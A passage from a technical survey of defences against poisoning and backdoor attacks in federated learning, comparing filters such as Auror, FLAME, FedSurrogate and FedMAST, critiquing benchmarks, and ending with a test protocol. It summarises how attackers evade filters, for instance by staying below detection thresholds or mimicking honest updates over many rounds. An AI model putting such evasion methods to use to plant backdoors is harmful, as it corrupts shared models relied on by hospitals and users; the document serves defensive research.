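A malicious client can skip a filter on its own device but not one on the server. But the server's detector has to score each client as a whole by its updates, so a single decision accepts or rejects everything that client has learned.

Filtering updates resembles ordinary data sanitization. The server scores each update, drops those beyond a threshold and averages the rest. But it may have only 10 to 50 updates to compare in a round, each with hundreds of thousands of parameters or more, and it has to repeat the filtering every round. The filters below also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

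Robust aggregation rules limit how far unusual updates can move the shared model, without trying to identify attackers. The coordinate median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. If three clients send 0.1, 0.2 and 9 for one parameter, the average is 3.1 and the median is 0.2. Krum uses the single update closest to its neighbours. These rules work best when honest clients resemble one another. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) tested such rules on CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among 50 clients. Krum cut the attack success rate from 85% to 2%, but accuracy fell from 78% to 46%. The median kept accuracy at 77% but left the attack success rate at 82%.

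### Early filters

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, proposed one of the first filters for clients. Their experiments divided handwritten digits or German traffic signs among 30 clients, up to nine of them malicious. Each malicious client filled its data set with copies of one kind of image and gave them all the same wrong label. Auror works in four steps:

1. For each parameter, split the clients into two groups by the values they sent early in training.
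2. Keep the parameter as evidence only if the centres of the two groups are more than a distance $\alpha$ apart.
3. For each parameter kept, mark the clients in the smaller group as suspicious.
4. Exclude clients that are suspicious for more than half of these parameters, and train again without them.

All the parameters that passed the second step were in the network's final layer, where changing labels has the most direct effect. Auror found every malicious client when between 10% and 30% of clients were malicious. The attack success rate fell below 5%, and accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than without an attack. Honest clients rarely came under suspicion. In one experiment, two honest clients fell into the smaller group for 3 of 64 parameters, far fewer than half.

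The distance $\alpha$ was 0.02 for digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs, so the operator has to adapt it to the data. An attacker can also avoid detection by staying below it. With 20% malicious clients, Auror detected all of them when 18% of their data was poisoned, but none at 14%. At 14%, the attack still made the model misread a 5 as a 3 in 34% of cases. Shen and colleagues regard this as a failed attack, but an operator might disagree.

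In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied a similar attack, in which malicious clients relabel one class as another, such as aeroplanes as birds. Their filter uses only the parameters that feed the output for the attacked class. The server collects these from updates over many rounds, puts them on a common scale and plots them along their first two principal components. Malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate groups, even when only one client in 50 was malicious. If the server does not know which class is under attack, it repeats the analysis for each class.

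Tolpegin and colleagues support this filter only with plots. They give no detection rate and no rule for separating the groups, and all their clients had IID data. They do show that the server has time to collect evidence before acting. When the attackers took part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds, the final model recognised the attacked class about as well as an unattacked one. Waiting for evidence would not help against model replacement, which can plant a backdoor in a single round.

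A third approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar inputs less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li et al., 2020) applied this idea to client updates. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) explains how the autoencoder learns what an ordinary update looks like. The server trains a copy of the model on its own data, samples weights from the copy at each epoch and trains the autoencoder on these samples.

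According to Ben Ghali and colleagues, the method did better than robust aggregation against attacks meant to ruin the model. However, it needs a large data set on the server, which most federated learning operators lack. A later system, FedCAM, needs only a very small data set, but it rejects every client whose error is above the average. This removes about half the clients in each round, whether or not any are malicious. Clients with the most unusual data often get scores similar to the attackers'. Ben Ghali and colleagues changed both the training and the cut-off, and report that their version rejected fewer than 1% of honest clients on two simple image sets.

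### FLAME step by step

*FLAME* (2021) combines a filter with two other protections, in case the filter misses an attacker. In round $t$, each client $i$ trains the previous shared model $G_{t-1}$ and returns a model $W_i$.

1. Compare directions. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of models, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.
2. Cluster. It groups the models by these distances and admits only those in the largest group.
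3. Clip. It measures the distance $e_i$ of every model from $G_{t-1}$ and takes the median of these distances, $S_t$. Each admitted model then becomes

$$W_i^c = G_{t-1} + (W_i - G_{t-1}) \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{e_i}\right)$$

4. Average and add noise. The server averages the clipped models and adds random noise to each parameter, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \quad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

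Clustering removes models that point in an unusual direction, as a model trained on a lot of poisoned data usually does. Clipping stops an attacker from dominating the average with an enlarged update. If five models lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 from the old model, the median distance is 3. If the model at distance 100 passes the clustering step, clipping moves it back to distance 3. An attacker cannot raise the median far while most clients are honest.

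A poisoned update with an ordinary direction and length passes both tests. The noise is meant to blur the small parameter changes its backdoor depends on, but it also affects everything else the model has learned. The formula comes from differential privacy, which hides individual contributions by adding noise, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ means more noise. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and 250,000 parameters, the total length of the noise is about $0.001 \times \sqrt{250{,}000} = 0.5$ times the median update length. With 11 million parameters, it is 3.3 times the median.

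Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, tested FLAME on four image sets with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The attack success rate never exceeded 2.2%, although Ding and colleagues measured 78% for FLAME on one of the same image sets. The filter rejected about 32% of the honest clients, or five of the 16. That left about 11 clients, the smallest majority of 20. The rejection rate was between 31.4% and 32.0% for every image set and attack, so it probably comes from how FLAME forms its largest group rather than from how unusual the rejected clients were.

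### When an honest client resembles an attacker

A better clustering rule could avoid some of these rejections, but others result from the data themselves. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the second matters mainly for diagnosing a rare disease. Of ten clients, eight are ordinary hospitals that send updates of roughly $(1, 0.1)$. An attacker, whose backdoor depends on the second parameter, sends $(0.6, 0.8)$. A specialist clinic with many cases of the disease sends $(0.5, 0.85)$.

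The cosine similarity between an update $u$ and the majority's $m$ is

$$\cos(u, m) = \frac{u \cdot m}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

This gives $0.68 / (1 \times 1.005) = 0.68$ for the attacker and $0.585 / (0.986 \times 1.005) = 0.59$ for the clinic. The server therefore cannot remove the attacker without also removing the clinic. A cut-off of 0.7 removes both, 0.65 removes only the clinic, and 0.5 keeps both.

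Clustering fails for the same reason, since the attacker's update and the clinic's have a similarity of 0.99. Clipping does not help either, because all ten updates are about the same length.

Filtering out the clinic's update along with the attacker's harms the clinic's patients. If the server could remove only the attacker's update, the average change in the second parameter would be 0.18. Removing both reduces it to 0.10, so the model learns little more about the rare disease than it could have learned from the ordinary hospitals. Its accuracy on common diseases may not fall at all.

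Similarly, if one class dominates an honest client's data, the client's update makes a real model favour that class, as a backdoor aimed at the class would. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, encountered this in a network without a server, where each participant checks its neighbours' updates. Their remedy is to reconstruct the trigger that each suspicious update seems to contain and compare the reconstructions made by several participants. The reconstructions resemble one another if the backdoor is genuine, and look like unrelated noise if the update comes from an honest participant with unusual data. This reduced the attack success rate from over 70% to below 7%, but it requires participants with their own data to examine one another's updates.

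*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) introduced AlignIns, a filter that examines the direction of each update at several levels of detail, down to the signs of its parameters. It can be much less effective when client data is non-IID. Abacha and colleagues tested it against three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the average attack success rate rose from 0.26% when every client had a similar mix of classes to 60.7% when the mixes differed.

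But greater variety does not always help the attacker. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, AlignIns kept the average attack success rate at 0.18% even with uneven data. Abacha and colleagues suggest that the malicious updates were easy to isolate because they were tightly grouped, while the honest ones pointed in many directions.

The table gives their results for one ordinary backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with uneven data. FedGrad compares client updates to the network's last layer. Snowball combines clustering with an autoencoder, but ran here without its warm-up stage, which may have disadvantaged it.

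| Filter | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 87.9% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% | 0.9% | 80.9% |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% | 5.0% | 69.9% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

FedSurrogate, FLAME, FedGrad and Snowball all caught nearly every malicious client, but the more honest clients they flagged, the more accuracy they lost. AlignIns flagged honest clients more often than malicious ones. It flagged more honest clients than FLAME but lost less accuracy, so the noise FLAME adds probably caused part of FLAME's loss.

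*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that adjusts its sensitivity from round to round. The method raises the size of each parameter change to a power, which exaggerates the largest changes before the server compares updates. With a power of 2, for example, changes of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is nine times the smaller instead of three times. The method uses a higher power when the updates are close together, which may mean that a stealthy attacker is imitating the others. When the updates are spread out, it uses a lower power and so becomes more lenient, although Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a wide spread can come from either a bold attack or diverse honest clients.

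### Comparing a client with its own past

A server that sees the same clients repeatedly can also check whether each one behaves consistently. FLDetector (2022) predicts a client's next model from earlier ones. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that FLDetector flags a client if the predicted and actual models differ greatly over several rounds.

In principle this is fairer to the specialist clinic, whose updates may differ from everyone else's but change predictably as training proceeds. It should work best against attackers who fabricate their updates, since a client that follows the training procedure but uses mislabelled data may be as predictable as an honest one.

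In experiments for *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately. The paper attributes this to non-IID data, which make honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart. It proposes tracing the malicious clients after the attack, with a method that identified them almost perfectly in its own tests. This can help an operator exclude them from future training, but by then the model has already been poisoned. FLDetector also needs clients to return often enough to have a history, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

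### Second chances and replacement

Newer designs accept that the first decision will often be wrong and try to correct it. The FedDLAD system of Ding and colleagues has three stages:

1. The server gives each client an outlier score, based on how closely its model connects to its nearest neighbours, and divides the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
2. It examines every parameter across all the updates. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the quartiles of the values that clients sent, a normal value lies between $Q_1 - \mu(Q_3 - Q_1)$ and $Q_3 + \mu(Q_3 - Q_1)$, where $\mu$ sets the tolerance. The server reverses the sign of any value outside this range.
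3. It averages the trusted updates and "pardons" the untrusted ones that point most nearly in the same direction, as long as their cosine similarity to the average is above zero. The pardoned updates then count towards the new shared model.

With 20% malicious clients and uneven data, FedDLAD reduced the attack success rate to 0.3–4.4% on four image sets. Accuracy was 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points lower than with plain averaging.

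When clients' data are non-IID, FedDLAD depends mainly on its second stage, which corrects individual parameters, including those from clients it trusts. The first stage sorts the clients, and in tests on three image sets with IID data, it cut the attack success rate to 0.5% or less on its own. With non-IID data, it left rates of 50%, 86% and 96%, and adding the second stage brought these down to between 1.8% and 8.2%.

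Reversing the sign of outlying values is a drastic correction, but setting them to zero or replacing them with the median left the attack success rate above 40%. Reversal works better, presumably because it trains the model against the attacker's change instead of leaving it out. But it can also train the model against an honest client's change. If the specialist clinic needs a parameter to rise by 0.85 while the other hospitals hardly change it, the server may record −0.85 and move the model away from what the clinic's patients need.

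Pardoning raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in the tests with non-IID data. However, it readmits clients in order of their similarity to the majority, so in the two-parameter example the attacker at 0.68 would return before the clinic at 0.59 if both updates reached this stage unchanged.

FedSurrogate, which Abacha and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces part of a suspicious update instead of dropping all of it. It starts from the observation that a backdoor tends to be concentrated in a few of the network's layers. For each layer $\ell$, the server computes the average cosine distance between the updates $\Delta_i^\ell$ of the $N$ clients:

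$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\right)$$

The server takes the five layers where clients disagree most and clusters the clients by these layers alone. A second check, which averages each client's scores over past rounds, can clear suspects or move trusted clients to the suspect group. For each client still under suspicion, the server replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the rest. Updates from trusted clients get a weight of 1, those from cleared suspects 0.7, and partly replaced updates 0.3.

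Across four image sets and three attacks, FedSurrogate flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest clients, and the attack success rate was at most 2.1%. The second check seems to matter a great deal. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, loosening it to clear more suspects cut the share of honest clients flagged from 24.7% to 3.7%, with no loss in detecting malicious ones. The paper's explanation of this check is confusing because it describes a high score as a sign of honesty, while its rules clear suspects with low scores.

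Partial replacement keeps more of a wrongly flagged client's update than exclusion does, but may still discard the most distinctive part of what the client has learned. The server replaces the layers where clients differ most, and a client with rare data may differ from the others because of those data. The clinic would still contribute, at a reduced weight, to what the model learns about common diseases, but could lose much of its influence on the rare one. Abacha and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which would barely reflect this loss.

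The method also needs a clear majority of honest clients. The attack success rate stayed below 1.6% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but rose to 15% when 40% were malicious and to 75% when 45% were.

### Combining several signals

An attacker can make an update look normal by one measure while it remains unusual by another. FedMAST, which Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, published in September 2026, therefore takes 22 measurements of each update. They include its length, its direction and the share of the change in the last layer. For measurement $k$ of client $i$, the server computes how far the value $x_{i,k}$ lies from the round's median:

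$$z_{i,k} = \frac{x_{i,k} - \text{med}_j(x_{j,k})}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}_j(x_{j,k})}$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations, and a few extreme clients can hardly distort either median. The server uses these values in three tests:

- The first looks for large deviations within the current round.
- The second combines pairs of measurements that an attacker would find hard to keep normal at the same time, using $\sqrt{z_{i,a}^2 + z_{i,b}^2}$. Two deviations of 2.5, for example, combine to 3.5.
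- The third compares the update with those the server accepted in earlier rounds.

The server normally rejects a client that fails at least two of these tests. It can also reject a client whose updates slowly drift in structure over the rounds it takes part in. If the round as a whole looks suspicious, the server takes the median of each parameter instead of the average and does not add the round to its record of normal behaviour.

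Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. Against six backdoor attacks, the attack success rate averaged between 0.9% and 2.6% over the last 100 rounds, and accuracy was at least 94%. When an attack imitated the direction of honest updates in every layer, the drift test caught 89.0% of the malicious updates and no other test caught more than 1.8%, which shows why they combined several signals. Against 3DFed, an attack in which malicious clients take on different roles, the drift test caught nothing, while the other tests caught every malicious update.

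The results of the main experiments depend on the server already having a record of 50 rounds without an attack. In a test without this record, FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the attack success rate reached about 20%. FedMAST then rejected all 98 later malicious updates. It also requires clients to keep a stable identity. Subramanian and colleagues did not test attackers who return under new names to escape their history.

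### Which clients the errors fall on

FedMAST's false positive rate was between 4.2% and 23.8%, depending on the attack. The errors were concentrated on a few clients. If they had been spread evenly, they would have mattered little, because each honest client would have lost only an occasional round and its data would still have counted in the others. Over the six experiments, FedMAST rejected 13.5% of all honest updates, but it rejected 69.2% of those from five clients' data sets and about 10% of those from the remaining honest clients. The five supplied 6.5% of the honest updates and received 33.2% of the wrongful rejections.

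In a test with more uneven data, the server rejected five honest clients 83% of the time, compared with 19% for the others, and the reason is not clear. The mix of labels does not explain the difference. The most common class made up 43.3% of these five clients' images on average, slightly less than the 45.9% for all clients, so an operator could not have picked them out in advance by counting their labels.

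In the same test, overall accuracy fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end. To notice such exclusions, an operator would have to count rejections for each client and, if possible, have the clients measure accuracy on their own data. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the filter separately for each client, which might stop the server from repeatedly rejecting the same honest clients. However, this could also let a malicious client that behaves consistently from the start establish its poisoned updates as normal.

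## Judging whether a federated filter works

A filter's designers usually choose the data, attacks and rival filters for its first tests, and those choices can strongly affect the results. FLAME, for example, did well in the tests by Abacha and colleagues but badly in one by Ding and colleagues. Tests by other researchers are a better guide, although some of these researchers have their own filters to promote.

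### Six common faults

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, examined 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found six faults in how they tested them:

1. Easy data. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, the handwritten digits, on which attacks do little damage even without a good defence. Only 20% used FEMNIST, whose characters come already divided by writer.
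2. Clients that are too alike. About half the papers gave every client IID data.
3. Slow training. About 40% used FedSGD, in which a client sends the result of a single gradient step per round. In the more usual FedAvg, it trains for longer before it reports back.
4. Small federations. Only 24% tested a large population of devices from which the server selects a few per round.
5. Weak attacks. About 40% used simple ones such as random noise or flipped labels.
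6. Overall accuracy only. Just 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients.

Slow training, unlike the other faults, makes attacks look more dangerous than they are. In an earlier test on MNIST with FedSGD, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds with FedAvg, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. Testing a defence only with FedSGD could therefore overstate its value, because faster training removes most of the problem.

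### Three defences tested again

Khan and colleagues then retested three well-known defences against attacks meant to ruin the model's overall accuracy, usually with 20% malicious clients.

The trimmed mean worked well on MNIST, where accuracy fell by at most two percentage points with FedAvg, but on CIFAR-10 the drop reached 50%. The results also depended on how the researchers divided the data among clients. One common method gives all clients about the same number of images and puts them in groups whose members have nearly identical data. Another draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so that clients differ in both the amount and the kind of data, as real ones do. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the most uneven version of each method gave similar accuracy without an attack (84% and 86%). Under attack, accuracy was 75% with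 the first method and 59% with the second. A stronger attack, which adjusts to the data in every round, lowered the second figure to 51%.

FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates depart from the server's predictions, made no errors on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but on FEMNIST it flagged nobody, so it missed every malicious client. Khan and colleagues next designed an attack in which malicious clients send updates close to the server's predictions. They tried it on 32 combinations of data set, training method and share of attackers. FLDetector missed at least some malicious clients in 30 of these and all of them in 20. Eight of the 20 were on FEMNIST, where it had already failed against an ordinary attack. In one case, it flagged 62% of the honest clients and still missed 30% of the malicious ones.

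FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server removes the clients that a detector has flagged, then replays the training from stored records and estimates most of the updates the remaining clients would have sent. On MNIST, this raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below the level before the attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were still 11 and 19 points below their pre-attack accuracy.

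FedRecover also depends on the detector's accuracy. When the detector missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 30% of honest ones, FedRecover raised accuracy on FEMNIST only from 66% to 67%, compared with 82% without any attack. Retraining from scratch might work better. In one comparison using the same amount of communication, retraining with only honest clients reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached about 76%.

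Khan and colleagues also show how overall accuracy can mislead. They removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class but one and attacked a model protected by the trimmed mean. Its overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% reached with the full training data under the same attack. But its average accuracy per class was only 27%, because it did well mainly on the class with the most images.

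These retests cover three defences, none of them against backdoors. They show that results on MNIST do not carry over to harder data, but not how the other 47 defences would perform.

### A benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two training methods and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round. The table gives average accuracy for the FedSGD training method under eight attacks that falsify updates to ruin the model.

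| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |
| Coordinate median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Size limit on updates | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Auror | 85.6% | 50.8% | 65.9% | 28.7% |
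| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% |

DnC applies a spectral score, similar to the one Tran and colleagues used on images, to a random selection of each update's parameters. It was about as good as FLTrust with IID data, but only FLTrust stayed near that level when the data was non-IID. On CIFAR-10, eight of the 16 defences that had a result did worse than plain averaging.

Part of the decline comes from the data rather than the attacks. Even without an attack, average accuracy across the defences on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.7% to 63.0% when the data became non-IID. The decline was much smaller with the other training method, in which clients train for longer between reports. DnC scored 76.5% with IID data and 75.4% with non-IID data, but on MNIST it still fell from 97.6% to 74.5%.

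Against seven attacks that poison the clients' data, most of them backdoors, the average attack success rate on MNIST was 76.7% with plain averaging, 22.2% with FLAME and 18.8% with FLTrust. With the longer local training, FLAME's rate was 6.3% for IID data and 40.3% for non-IID data. With FedSGD, Auror's rate rose from 13.4% for IID data to 67.7% for non-IID data, slightly above the 62.5% for plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data, whether attackers falsify updates or poison data.

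FLTrust's good results depend on the server's trusted data, which in this benchmark came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Many operators have no such data.

The complaint about weak attacks only partly holds in this benchmark. Random noise and reversed updates, which Khan and colleagues count as naive, were among the most damaging attacks. Random noise lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.3%. A more sophisticated attack, A Little Is Enough, lowered it only to 70.1%, because its standard formula chose too small a change for these data. A sophisticated attack with untuned settings can therefore be an easier test than a simple one. But label flipping was weak, as its reputation suggests, with an average success rate of 9.1% on CIFAR-10.

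### Nine filters on unevenly divided data

Data can be non-IID in several ways, and most defence papers test only one or two. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares nine existing defences on IID data and five kinds of non-IID data. Three kinds varied the mix of classes across clients, one added a different amount of noise to each client's images, and one varied how much data each client held. The server selected 10 of 100 clients per round, and 20% of clients were malicious.

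The table shows the highest success rate that any of five backdoor attacks achieved against each defence. Sentiment-140 is a set of Twitter posts labelled as positive or negative.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Sentiment-140, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 8.9% | 18.9% | 90.8% |
| MESAS | 9.9% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| AGSD | 5.6% | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| FLARE | 10.7% | 34.3% | 60.0% |
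| FLIP | 3.5% | 37.7% | 60.8% |
| FLDetector | 10.2% | 47.1% | 45.6% |
| FLAME | 7.3% | 52.1% | 22.8% |
| FreqFed | 6.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| FLGuard | 10.1% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

With IID data, all nine look adequate on CIFAR-10, and an operator would have little reason to prefer one over another. With non-IID data they differ widely, and the ranking depends on the task. FLTrust was the safest on images and among the worst on text. FLAME did best on text but let one attack on images succeed more than half the time. (On text, the clean model misclassifies more than a fifth of the posts, so ordinary mistakes could account for rates of around 20%.)

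The table leaves out one of the five non-IID settings for text because that setting gives each client only two classes, and Sentiment-140 has only two in total. Every client should therefore have had both, much as with IID data. Yet with one simple backdoor, the attack success rate against FLTrust was 3.3% for IID data and 50.8% in this setting. Lyu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Lyu and colleagues also had a reason to want the existing defences to fail, because they were proposing a rival, GeminiGuard. In their tests, the attack success rate against GeminiGuard never exceeded 1.2%, and it also withstood an adaptive attack they designed themselves. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so the exact rates for the other nine defences deserve some caution. The general pattern is more credible, because Zhang and colleagues, who had no rival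 filter to promote, also found that several defences failed on non-IID data.

### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose two filters each face ten attacks. Against filter A, every attack succeeds 10% of the time. Against filter B, nine attacks succeed 1% of the time and the tenth succeeds 91% of the time. Both filters have an average attack success rate of 10%, but an attacker who knows about filter B will use the tenth attack.

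The results from Lyu and colleagues show a similar pattern. Across all 30 combinations of attack and data division on CIFAR-10, FLTrust and FLAME had close average rates, 11.2% and 14.7%, but FLTrust's worst result was 18.9% and FLAME's was 52.1%.

Averaging repeated runs causes the same problem. If a backdoor's success rate is 2% in each of four runs and 92% in the fifth, the average is 20%. None of the five models has a rate close to that, and the operator will deploy only one of them.

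### Counting the attackers

A test also has to separate the strength of an attack from the number of clients that carry it out. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found that research on distributed backdoors had confused the two for years. In such an attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. The original study compared four clients, each with one piece, against a single client with the whole trigger. It attributed the better result to splitting the trigger, although four clients also send more poisoned updates than one.

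Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of these attacks, and none compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers. They then made this comparison in 875 training runs, most of them with four malicious clients among 100. Adding attackers raised the average attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the attackers tuned both versions equally well. In a repeat of the original experiment, one attacker who sent four poisoned updates had a success rate within 6.1 points of that of four attackers who sent one each.

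The same researchers tested four defences on CIFAR-10. In each round, the server selected ten of the 100 clients at random. The attack success rates in the table are for the complete trigger.

| Defence | Accuracy | Malicious updates accepted | Success, complete trigger in training | Success, split trigger in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLTrust | 86.5% | 63.5% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
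| FLAME | 81.5% | 21.8% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Size limit with noise | 86.6% | 100% | 71.5% | 60.7% |

The accuracy and acceptance figures are for clients that trained on the complete trigger. FLTrust accepted malicious updates at nearly three times FLAME's rate, but the backdoor was weaker under FLTrust. Because FLTrust also weights the updates it accepts, an accepted update may still have little influence. So the share of attackers a filter catches is a poor substitute for measuring how the final model behaves.

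Splitting the trigger into pieces did not help the attacker evade these filters, but it did change what the model learned. When a model was trained on the pieces, its response rate to the most effective single piece was a median of 86% of its rate for the whole trigger, compared with 19% when it was trained on the whole trigger. A defence could in principle disable the whole trigger and leave a piece that still works. This did not happen when Lian and colleagues repaired backdoored models. They also checked 15 papers that use the original attack as a benchmark, and none had tested for it.

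The position of the trigger pieces also mattered. The original attack places them close together, where splitting the trigger brings no advantage. When the researchers moved the pieces to the corners of the image, the split trigger outperformed the complete one, and its lead grew after the attack stopped. A defence that passes a test against the usual layout has therefore been tested against a relatively weak form of the attack.

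### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Koh and colleagues had shown that ordinary data filters can fail against poison designed to pass them, and attacks on federated filters have since taken the same approach. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) considers a single malicious client that tries to make the shared model misclassify a few chosen inputs with high confidence. The client alternates between making the attack effective and keeping its update inconspicuous. The paper also reports that aggregation rules designed to tolerate arbitrary false updates were not robust to these attacks.

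Later researchers found it hard to make this attack work under other conditions. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, its average success rate across the defences was 43.0% on MNIST but only 5.1% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the many settings that an attacker must adjust for each data set and training method.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang et al., 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which use rare inputs instead of an artificial trigger. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the attacker relabels examples that honest clients are unlikely to have, such as digits in an unusual historical handwriting. The attacker can also keep each update within a size limit. This attack needed less adjustment and did better in the benchmark, with average success rates of 59.7% on MNIST and 40.5% on CIFAR-10.

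*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) describes an attack that combines three techniques. The attacker chooses natural-looking inputs, spreads the change over many rounds and keeps malicious updates similar to honest ones. In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack planted backdoors despite each of ten defences, including FLAME, FreqFed and Krum. Some defences excluded the malicious updates in certain rounds, but not consistently enough to stop the attack. They also rejected many honest updates, which helped the attacker by leaving fewer to correct the model.

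However, the conditions favoured the attacker. Three of the ten clients in each round were malicious for 300 consecutive rounds, giving up to 900 poisoned updates, compared with about 80 in the 200-round attacks by Lian and colleagues. Neves also tried an attacker with only one client in 1,000, which the server selected about 15 times in 1,000 rounds. The backdoor still took hold, but no defence was running, so this result does not show that such a weak attacker could get past a filter.

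### The case that simple defences are enough

Attackers in most of these experiments control a far larger share of the clients than a real attacker could. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Back to the Drawing Board* on this point. The team includes researchers from Google, which runs federated learning on phones. In the paper's first version, Shejwalkar (2021) objected that earlier studies often assumed impractically high percentages of compromised clients or gave attackers unrealistic abilities. According to Khan and colleagues, the paper concludes that federated learning is highly robust under practical conditions with simple defences that add little overhead.

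The argument is strongest for large populations of phones. With 300,000 clients, an attacker must control 60,000 separate devices to reach a 20% share. At a more plausible share of 0.1%, a server that selects 50 clients per round will pick a malicious one about once in 20 rounds, and updates from honest clients can undo much of the damage in between. A limit on the size of updates prevents that one client from replacing the model.

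When few clients are malicious, an elaborate filter may do more harm than the attack. Suppose 10,000 clients take part, ten of them malicious, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of honest clients. It would exclude 999 honest clients to catch at most ten attackers.

Later evidence supports this argument for attacks on overall accuracy. Khan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, with plain averaging and no filter. An attack did serious damage when 20% of the clients were malicious but had no effect when fewer than 2% were. But Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured some damage on three other data sets with as few as 0.01% malicious clients, so the safe share depends on the task. The two studies are not fully independent, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both.

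The argument does not extend easily to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues focused on indiscriminate attacks, which have to outweigh the honest clients on ordinary inputs. A backdoor changes the model only on inputs that honest clients rarely or never have, so their updates counteract it much less. The Reddit backdoor by Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to control only 0.01% of users when the server used plain averaging. A size limit would weaken that attack, but in the table above it did not stop a backdoor from four malicious clients in 100, which succeeded 71.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. It also did not stop repeated attacks on rare inputs in the experiments by Lycklama and colleagues.

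An attacker could not plausibly control 4% of all phones, but might control four organisations in a federation of 100. The case for simple defences is therefore good for indiscriminate attacks on very large federations, unsettled for backdoors in those federations, and weak for backdoors in small ones.

### A test protocol

To find out whether a filter will work, an operator should test it under conditions close to those of the planned system. The following protocol avoids the faults described above.

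1. Data sets. Use at least two, one of them from the intended task. One should come already divided among real users, as FEMNIST and the Stack Overflow posts do. Run each attack against plain averaging first, and leave out any combination in which it does no harm, because every filter would appear to pass.

2. Client split. Begin with IID data as a reference, then vary the mix of classes and the amount of data per client separately. Include a few honest clients with rare but legitimate data. Report each split on its own.

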